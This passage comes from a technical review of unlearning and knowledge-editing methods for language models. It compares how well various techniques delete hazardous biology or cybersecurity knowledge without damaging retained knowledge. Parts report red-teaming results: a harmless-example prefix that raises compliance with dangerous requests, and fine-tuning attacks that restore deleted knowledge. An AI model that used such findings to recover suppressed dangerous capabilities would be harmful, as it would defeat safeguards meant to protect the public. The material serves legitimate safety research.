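| GradDiff | 16 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 64 |
| NPO | 96 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 85 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 87 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 84 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 88 |

Every method badly damaged knowledge of the shuttle, while most left general knowledge almost unchanged. The shuttle scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of only about 25 questions, but a fall from 44 per cent to zero is too large to be noise. GradDiff damaged everything, but the other methods mainly damaged the knowledge closest to what they were meant to delete. This seems to be because the two share content.

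RMU's result shows how superficial the shared content can be. RMU suppressed the model's knowledge of the shuttle, but some question could still elicit each target fact. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU took effect whenever the capitalized word "Challenger" appeared, so it also disrupted questions about Challenger Deep, the ocean trench, and even about the word's spelling. These harmless questions shared a name with the target, and nothing in the training data had taught the model to treat that name differently in different contexts.

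Peleg and colleagues next applied the same methods using SUITE, a dataset that more carefully separates the facts to remove from the knowledge to keep. It includes harmless questions about the shuttle, unrelated questions that contain the word "Challenger", and questions phrased like those about the target. The original model averaged 51.1 per cent across all the knowledge to be kept. Switching from the simpler data to SUITE raised that average after GradDiff from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent and reduced the share of target facts remaining from 16 to 4 per cent. With SUITE, most other methods also removed more of the target facts and preserved more of the other knowledge. RMU preserved slightly more but still failed to remove the facts, and NPO removed far more while preserving about the same amount.

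Removing four topics in succession was harder, even with the better data. GradDiff reduced accuracy on the closest tier from 44.0 to 17.3 per cent, but the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.0 to 57.2. The loss barely showed in this average benchmark, as both explanations predict when damage is confined to a small area. The best method, the group's own JensUn++, kept accuracy on the closest tier at 38.7 per cent while leaving only 3 per cent of the target facts accessible. But it trains the model to refuse, so the facts may still be in the weights.

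For GradDiff on the Challenger facts, better data reduced the loss of retained knowledge from 27.3 points to 5.9. The model started with the same features and overlaps in both cases, so incidental overlap and shared content did not make most of that damage unavoidable.

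## Deletion methods that try to avoid the damage

SUITE reduces damage through better training data, while other methods work directly on the network's geometry. Some restrict edits to directions that harmless knowledge doesn't use, and others intervene during training to reduce the overlap between features. Most of them assume that feature directions overlap (premise 2) but try to remove one feature without disturbing the rest, which premise 3 rules out.

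### Editing along unused directions

In knowledge editing, a clean edit is possible if the retained keys leave a suitable direction free. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. The method replaces individual facts rather than deleting subjects, but a deletion would face the same constraint.

1. Take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, record their keys at the layer to be edited, and compute the matrix C that MEMIT uses.
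2. Find the eigenvectors of C. Each one is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how far the sampled keys extend along it.
3. Treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free, and let P be the projection onto the free directions.
4. Find the weight change of the form ΔP that best produces the new facts, with penalties on its size and on any disturbance to earlier edits.

If the retained keys had no component along the free directions, P would map them all to zero, and an edit of any size would leave their values unchanged.

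Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3, in batches of 100, using the CounterFact dataset. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column covers facts about closely related subjects, which the edits should not change.

| Method | Successful edits (%) | Success on paraphrases (%) | Neighbouring facts intact (%) |
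|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit also kept the model's scores on six general language tasks at their original level through 3,000 edits, while the older methods pushed them towards zero. But scores on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 21 points. As in the unlearning results, general knowledge survived and the damage fell close to the target. A random sample of Wikipedia facts gives the neighbours of any particular edit little special protection.

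Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the main results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, with nearly the same scores, including 69.0 per cent for neighbouring facts. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. Editing on that scale also weakened general abilities and made models worse at refusing harmful requests.

### When retained knowledge fills the space

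AlphaEdit's guarantee requires directions that no retained key uses, and real models don't seem to have any. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that C normally has full rank, so the sampled keys extend at least slightly along every direction. AlphaEdit's threshold treats the faintly used directions as unused, so each edit slightly changes what the model retains. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3, this leakage kept growing and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which doesn't use a projection. BetaEdit restores the penalty on changes to retained keys and adds earlier edits to the protected set. The paper reports that the method still works after 10,000 edits.

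A short calculation, which follows from the minimum-norm edit and is not a published result, gives the most that can leak. Suppose every key has length one. Let s be the share of the edited key's squared length that lies in the supposedly free directions, and let ε be the same share for a retained key. The smallest weight change that shifts the edited key's value by δ, using only those directions, shifts the retained key's value by at most

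‖δ‖ √(ε/s)

If the retained key has 1 per cent of its squared length in the free space and the edited key has 25 per cent, the leakage is at most 20 per cent of the edit. If the edited key also has only 1 per cent there, the limit is 100 per cent. The typical leakage would be smaller, because most retained keys point in other directions within the free space. Still, the method works well only if the target extends much further into that space than the retained knowledge does.

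When every direction carries something worth keeping, the developer has to compromise. Protecting more directions reduces the damage to retained knowledge but leaves less room to change the target. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this limitation in AlphaEdit, where the projection weakens an edit whose key lies mostly along heavily used directions.

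Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, measured this trade-off in Llama-3. They lowered AlphaEdit's threshold so that the projection protected more directions. Neighbouring facts survived better, but the edits succeeded much less often and carried over less well to paraphrases. They attribute the weaker edits to the protected directions also containing information that the edit needs.

They also found that the projection explains little of AlphaEdit's success. At the default threshold it blocks only a few dozen directions, and switching it off hardly changed the results. The penalty on the size of the weight change mattered far more. Performance collapsed when the penalty was very weak and largely recovered when it was stronger. AlphaEdit seems to preserve knowledge mainly by making small changes rather than by finding unused space. This is useful to developers, because small changes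 do little harm where overlaps are small, but it isn't an example of a clean edit. FisherEdit replaces the projection with a larger penalty on the weights that most affect the model's predictions. On the same model, it raised the score for neighbouring facts from 73.3 to 75.7 per cent, with a similar rate of successful edits.

### Protecting the harmless side of a dangerous subject

A developer who wants to delete a model's cyberattack skills cares more about preserving its knowledge of defensive security than random Wikipedia facts. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* builds its protected set from harmless questions that closely match dangerous ones. For example, it might pair a question about verifying a security patch with one about exploiting the flaw the patch fixes.

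The method runs the harmless questions through the model and finds the smallest set of directions that holds 95 per cent of the activations' total squared length. It then bars the edit from acting on those directions. One version, Projected LoRA, trains a small add-on to the weights to predict dangerous text badly. The other, closed-form surgery, needs no training and changes a weight matrix W in a single step:

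W′ = W − W P_f P_free

P_free removes the protected directions from an activation vector, and P_f keeps the part of the remainder that lies along the main directions of dangerous text. An activation entirely within the protected directions passes through unchanged. Those directions account for 95 per cent of the harmless activations' squared length, and the method may change the other 5 per cent.

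The number of directions left for the edit depends on how much harmless material the developer protects. The table shows how many remain in a layer about three-quarters of the way through each of four models under the stricter requirement, which protects 99 per cent of the squared length.

| Model | Layer width | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
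| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 2,418 | 2,058 | 1,852 | 1,272 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2,560 | 2,403 | 1,967 | 1,696 | 1,000 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 1,885 | 1,421 | 1,137 | 556 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 2,560 | 2,400 | 1,970 | 1,699 | 1,031 |

The paper concludes that protecting harmless knowledge doesn't use up the free dimensions. But their number was still falling at 500 questions, and harmless computer science covers far more than that. Counting free dimensions is also the wrong test, because they are useful only if the dangerous activations extend into them. If a dangerous question and its harmless partner produce nearly the same activations, protecting the harmless question's activations also protects most of the dangerous question's.

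The experiments edited the attention output weights in the last quarter of each model's layers, where the protected directions took up the smallest share of the space. The next table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and on MMLU. The edit should lower accuracy on the WMDP questions without lowering it on MMLU.

| Model | WMDP: original | WMDP: Projected LoRA | WMDP: surgery | MMLU: original | MMLU: Projected LoRA | MMLU: surgery |
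|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 | 28.1 | 31.5 | 52.4 | 32.3 | 41.1 |

Three of the models lost almost no knowledge. Granite lost much more, but with Projected LoRA it dropped 20 points on general knowledge and only 10 on cybersecurity. Protecting more directions in Granite restored some of its general knowledge, but also some of the dangerous knowledge.

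Projected LoRA reduced the share of dangerous requests that Qwen complied with from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent. SmolLM, which almost never refused anything before the edit, didn't change. The paper concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusals they could already produce. In a separate test on the edited Qwen, putting one harmless question and answer before each dangerous request raised compliance from 1.5 to 15.8 per cent. Under the main settings, the models still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the matched harmless questions, but this score also counts incorrect answers as successes.

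These results don't prove that a clean deletion was impossible. The facts may lie mostly in other weights, in which case editing the late attention layers would do little regardless of the geometry. But the results also include no example of forgetting without general damage. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would leave shared content in the model, where it could still help with dangerous tasks.

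### Removing common features from the update

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) protects a much smaller set of directions. To learn why suppressing one fact damages others, Sondej and Yang first compared the weight change that suppresses "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model with the changes that suppress other statements. The similarity between two such changes is a normalised version of the two-overlap rule for training steps.

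| Statement | Similarity to the change for France (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84 |
| The French fact, in German | 54 |
| The French fact, in Spanish | 48 |
| The French fact, in Russian | 16 |
| The French fact, in Portuguese | 4 |

A training step to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France would therefore affect the English statement about Madrid more than the Paris fact stated in another language. Most of the overlap evidently comes from features the two English statements share, such as those for grammar and capital cities, and not from the network's limited capacity.

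CIR tries to remove these common features before computing the weight change. It works on the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons where Sondej and Yang think the model mainly stores its knowledge.

1. Run the dangerous text through the model, and record each MLP's input activations and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the average of the activations and the directions in which they vary most (their principal components). Do the same for the gradients.
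3. On the next pass through the text, project out the average and the first 24 components from the activations, and the average and the first 36 components from the gradients.
4. Multiply what remains to get the weight change.
5. Recompute the common directions after each pass, since they drift as the model changes.

The projection applies only to the weight change, so the model keeps its common features. If a harmless text's activations lie entirely in the removed directions, they have no overlap with the cleaned activations, and the edit has no effect on that text.

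Sondej and Yang first tried dropping whole entries of the activation and gradient vectors. This worked better than dropping individual weights but still caused damage, which they attribute to superposition. Their remedy, using directions instead of entries, is also the answer to the neuron version of the argument.

CIR was tested on 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity facts from WMDP in Llama-3.1-8B. After the deletion, the model was fine-tuned on other dangerous facts to see whether the deleted ones came back. Measured after this fine-tuning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best rival method on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity.

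Those ratios are imprecise. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means the rival lowered it by at most 1.25 points, and dividing by such a small number gives an unstable result. An earlier abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gave ratios of 30 and 6. The paper also reports that CIR did 30 times less damage to general performance, a figure that reflects the stopping rules. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent but allowed the rivals a rise of 3 per cent, because under the tighter limit no rival lowered accuracy by more than one point.

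A tuning experiment on the cybersecurity questions shows the projection's effect more clearly. All three methods edited the same layers, used no retain set and could raise the loss by up to 0.5 per cent. After the attack, accuracy was 57.2 per cent for Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes activations on dangerous text away from their original values. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7 per cent, and a loss function aimed directly at the MLP outputs lowered it to 37.4 per cent. This is real forgetting with a small average increase in loss, though accuracy is still above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

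The result counts against premise 5, at least for ordinary training-based deletion. CIR projects out about 25 of the 4,096 activation dimensions and doesn't specifically target small overlaps between rare features. If crowding among those features caused most of the damage, CIR should have helped much less. But a few facts could still be seriously harmed when average loss rises by only 0.1 per cent, and Sondej and Yang didn't test closely related knowledge one fact at a time, as Peleg and colleagues did for the space shuttle.

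Damage also made forgetting less durable. In 50 runs with various settings, Sondej and Yang marked the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 per cent. The attack generally undid the forgetting after that point but not before it. They think training past that point breaks general features, which retraining on the attacker's data then repairs. This fits the prediction that repairing shared content also restores dangerous knowledge.

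CIR assumes that common features are irrelevant to the danger. This is plausible for isolated facts, but less so for a whole field. If every text on enhancing viruses involves the same laboratory technique, CIR may classify the technique as common and fail to remove it. The developers acknowledge a similar problem with tendencies such as deception, whose features may appear in many texts.

### Confining a subject to its own weights

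A developer who controls the original training can try to prevent the entanglement. Gradient routing does this by limiting which weights each kind of text can change. One variant, selective gradient masking, was originally a removal method in which the developer deletes the biology subnetwork after training. Wybitul and colleagues used it to vary how separately a model stores biology.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared masking with two filters that removed biology from the training data. The weak filter dropped only Wikipedia articles classified as biology, while the strict filter also dropped adjacent subjects such as medicine and chemistry. When models performed equally well on the knowledge to keep, masking removed more biology than either filter.

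This comparison is demanding because the usual ideal for unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set. Filtering falls short of that ideal in practice because no list of articles covers all of a subject and nothing else. The weak filter leaves in the biology that appears in medical articles, and the strict filter removes those articles along with the medicine in them.

Mislabelled data makes filtering less effective, because a biology article with the wrong label trains the whole network. *Beyond Data Filtering* notes that gradient routing removed knowledge better than filtering when some labels were wrong, and so did Redirection for Erasing Memory, a related method for models that have finished training. A plausible reason is that an unlabelled biology text still activates the biology subnetwork, which can then learn much of what is new in the text. This leaves less for the rest of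 the network to learn, and deleting the subnetwork removes what it learned.

Masking has to happen during the main training run, so applying it to an existing model, or to a danger that someone identifies later, takes a lot of compute. It also leaves the model less capacity for biology than ordinary training would.

Masking can reduce the damage when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap incidentally in the network, but it can't help when both depend on the same facts. For example, leaving knowledge of how infections spread in the main network lets anyone use it, while removing it makes the network worse at answering questions about vaccination.

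### How the training text presents a fact

The wording of the training data affects how cleanly a developer can later delete knowledge from a model. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned language models with two to seven billion parameters on facts about invented people, so they controlled every training sentence that stated those facts. They then deleted some of the facts by gradient ascent or with task vectors, and measured the trade-off between forgetting those facts and retaining the rest.

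In the first set of experiments, the training data stated each fact either once or in three different wordings. Using three wordings for the facts to be deleted made forgetting harder, while using three for the facts to be kept made it easier. Using three wordings for all facts improved the overall trade-off between forgetting and retention.

When the training text combined several facts in one passage, as a real biography would, deleting one person's birth date while keeping the other details was much harder than deleting the whole passage. Deleting only the birth date became easier when each fact had its own sentence.

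Wu and colleagues changed only the training text and kept the network's size and the facts it learned the same, so a shortage of dimensions can't account for these differences. The results therefore weaken the claim that the damage is unavoidable, since a developer could paraphrase the harmless material and keep it apart from the dangerous material. They also suggest why virology may be difficult, because a paper on enhancing a virus mixes the two throughout. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the main training run works the same way. Rewording also can't help if the dangerous task needs a fact that the developer wants to keep.

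### More neurons for the same number of weights

The most direct way to give features more room is to widen the network. This normally adds weights and takes more compute, but Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, widened small networks without increasing the number of nonzero weights. A wider layer might no longer have more features than dimensions, as premise 1 claims it does, and its features would at least be less crowded.

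The method first trains a network until it has almost stopped improving. It then replaces each neuron with two or more copies and divides the neuron's incoming weights among them, so that no two copies share an input. Each copy also needs outgoing weights, so the method deletes the smallest weights until the network has as many as it did before the split. Finally, it trains the network further.

Their simplest test used logical formulas like those Kodama and colleagues used to study deletion. A network with eight neurons learned eight clauses, each with four variables, and reached 78.7 per cent accuracy. Doubling the neurons without adding weights raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent when each clause's variables stayed together on one copy of a neuron, and to 88.7 per cent when the researchers divided them at random. They calculate that doubling the neurons makes two four-variable clauses about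 128 times less likely to collide on a neuron. The benefit was generally largest where many clauses had to share few neurons, as one would expect if interference was the problem. Widening also improved the accuracy of image classifiers.

Kong and colleagues make claims about accuracy and interference but not about deletion, so it is still unknown whether their wider networks are easier to edit cleanly. Their results may not carry over to language models. They added neurons inside a layer, but much of the overlap in a language model is in the residual stream, which would stay as narrow as before. They also chose formulas in which no variable appears in more than one clause, so there was no shared content that might have limited the benefit. In the formula A + B/m, extra width can reduce only B/m, the damage due to incidental overlap.

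The experiment would be fairly easy to run because Kodama and colleagues can already read each clause from a network's weights and check whether it comes back after deletion. Researchers could delete the same clause from an ordinary network and a widened one, then compare the damage to the remaining clauses, first when the clauses have separate variables and then when they share them.
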